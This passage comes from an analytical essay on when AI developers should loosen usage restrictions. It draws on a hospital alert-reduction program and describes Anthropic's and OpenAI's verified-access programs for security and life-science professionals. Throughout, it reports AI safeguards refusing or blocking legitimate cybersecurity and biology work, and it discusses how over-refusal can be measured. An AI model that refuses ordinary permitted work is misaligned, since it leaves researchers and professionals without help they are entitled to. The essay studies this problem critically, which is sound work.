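The program also took fairly little time. Its leaders spent about 120 hours preparing the training and data, and participants spent from two to more than 20 hours. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *VUMC Clickbusters program helps reduce EHR alerts* (2022) reports that the hospital has continued the work, with staff reviewing every alert at least once every two years. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* describes a later project there, in which software searched records of how staff had responded to alerts and proposed exceptions. The proposals that experts approved could have eliminated 9.3% of alerts. But the software used records from 2019, and later manual reviews had already identified some of the same changes, so this figure can't be added to the Clickbusters reduction.

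McCoy and colleagues counted alerts rather than injuries, so their results don't show whether patients became safer or whether any of the ten discarded alerts would have helped someone. Anthropic's reports of falling block counts have the same weakness. Participants also chose the alerts from a ranked list rather than at random, so the 12% they turned off is a poor estimate of how many alerts the hospital could do without.

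AI developers would find it harder than hospitals to learn from users which restrictions are unnecessary. When a doctor dismisses a warning and carries on, the hospital learns that a trained person considered it irrelevant. Someone whose request an AI system blocks usually can't override the decision. The developer could add a button for reporting mistakes, but people with harmful aims would press it too.

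### What AI developers have published

Anthropic has published two conditions for loosening its cybersecurity restrictions. It expects to block high-risk work, such as penetration testing, until it has better ways to give access only to people it trusts. It also says that if many widely available models can find a particular software flaw, Fable 5 should be allowed to find and fix it. These conditions work as removal criteria because someone could check whether they are met. But Anthropic doesn't specify how many models count as "many", how good the access controls must be, or when it will next check.

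Anthropic's other statements are less specific. Its *Usage Policy* (2026) promises updates as technology and risks evolve, which could mean more restrictions or fewer. When the company announced Fable 5's revised biology filter, it gave no threshold that a future revision would have to meet. A published threshold would let outsiders see whether a restriction was still needed, though it could also show attackers how much misuse the company tolerates.

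### Verified access instead of removal

Developers can also keep a restriction for the public and lift it for people whose identity and work they have checked. In October 2026, Anthropic expanded its program for security professionals into three levels of access, each with fewer blocks than the public models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models block most cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can now also apply to use that model, and a separate program serves life scientists. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that OpenAI's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for legitimate researchers. Through this program, OpenAI offers selected institutions a less restricted service after considering their safety and security controls.

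The earlier example shows why exempting some users can work better than keeping or removing a rule for everyone. Suppose 4,000 of the 20,000 harmless requests that the rule blocks come from professionals, who lose $8 each time, while everyone else loses $0.50. Professionals then bear $32,000 of the $40,000 monthly cost. If checks ensure that only 1 in 10,000 of their requests is harmful, and 2% of those would do real damage, blocking their requests prevents about 0.008 cases a month. That would be worthwhile only if each case cost more than $4 million. The developer can exempt professionals and still block the riskier requests from the public.

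The estimate of 2% may be too low for this group, because a skilled person can do more with a dangerous answer. Attackers can also steal verified users' accounts. Developers partly compensate by supervising these users more closely. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's program as one in which security specialists accept more monitoring in return for fewer filters. Some specialists may be unable to accept the monitoring, for example because they have promised their clients confidentiality.

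The savings also depend on how many professionals qualify. If only a quarter of those in the example qualified, the monthly cost would fall by $8,000 instead of $32,000. Independent researchers, students and people in countries that a program doesn't cover would still face the full restriction. OpenAI's program is open only to institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, which probably excludes many small laboratories.

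Verified access could make a restriction on the public version last longer. Security professionals and biologists are among the users best able to recognize a mistaken block and explain the mistake. Once they have their own version, they have less reason to complain about the public one, and the developer may take the drop in complaints as a sign that the filter has improved. To avoid this, the developer should keep measuring over-refusal separately among unverified users and ask some of the verified professionals to review a sample of the public requests that the filter still blocks.
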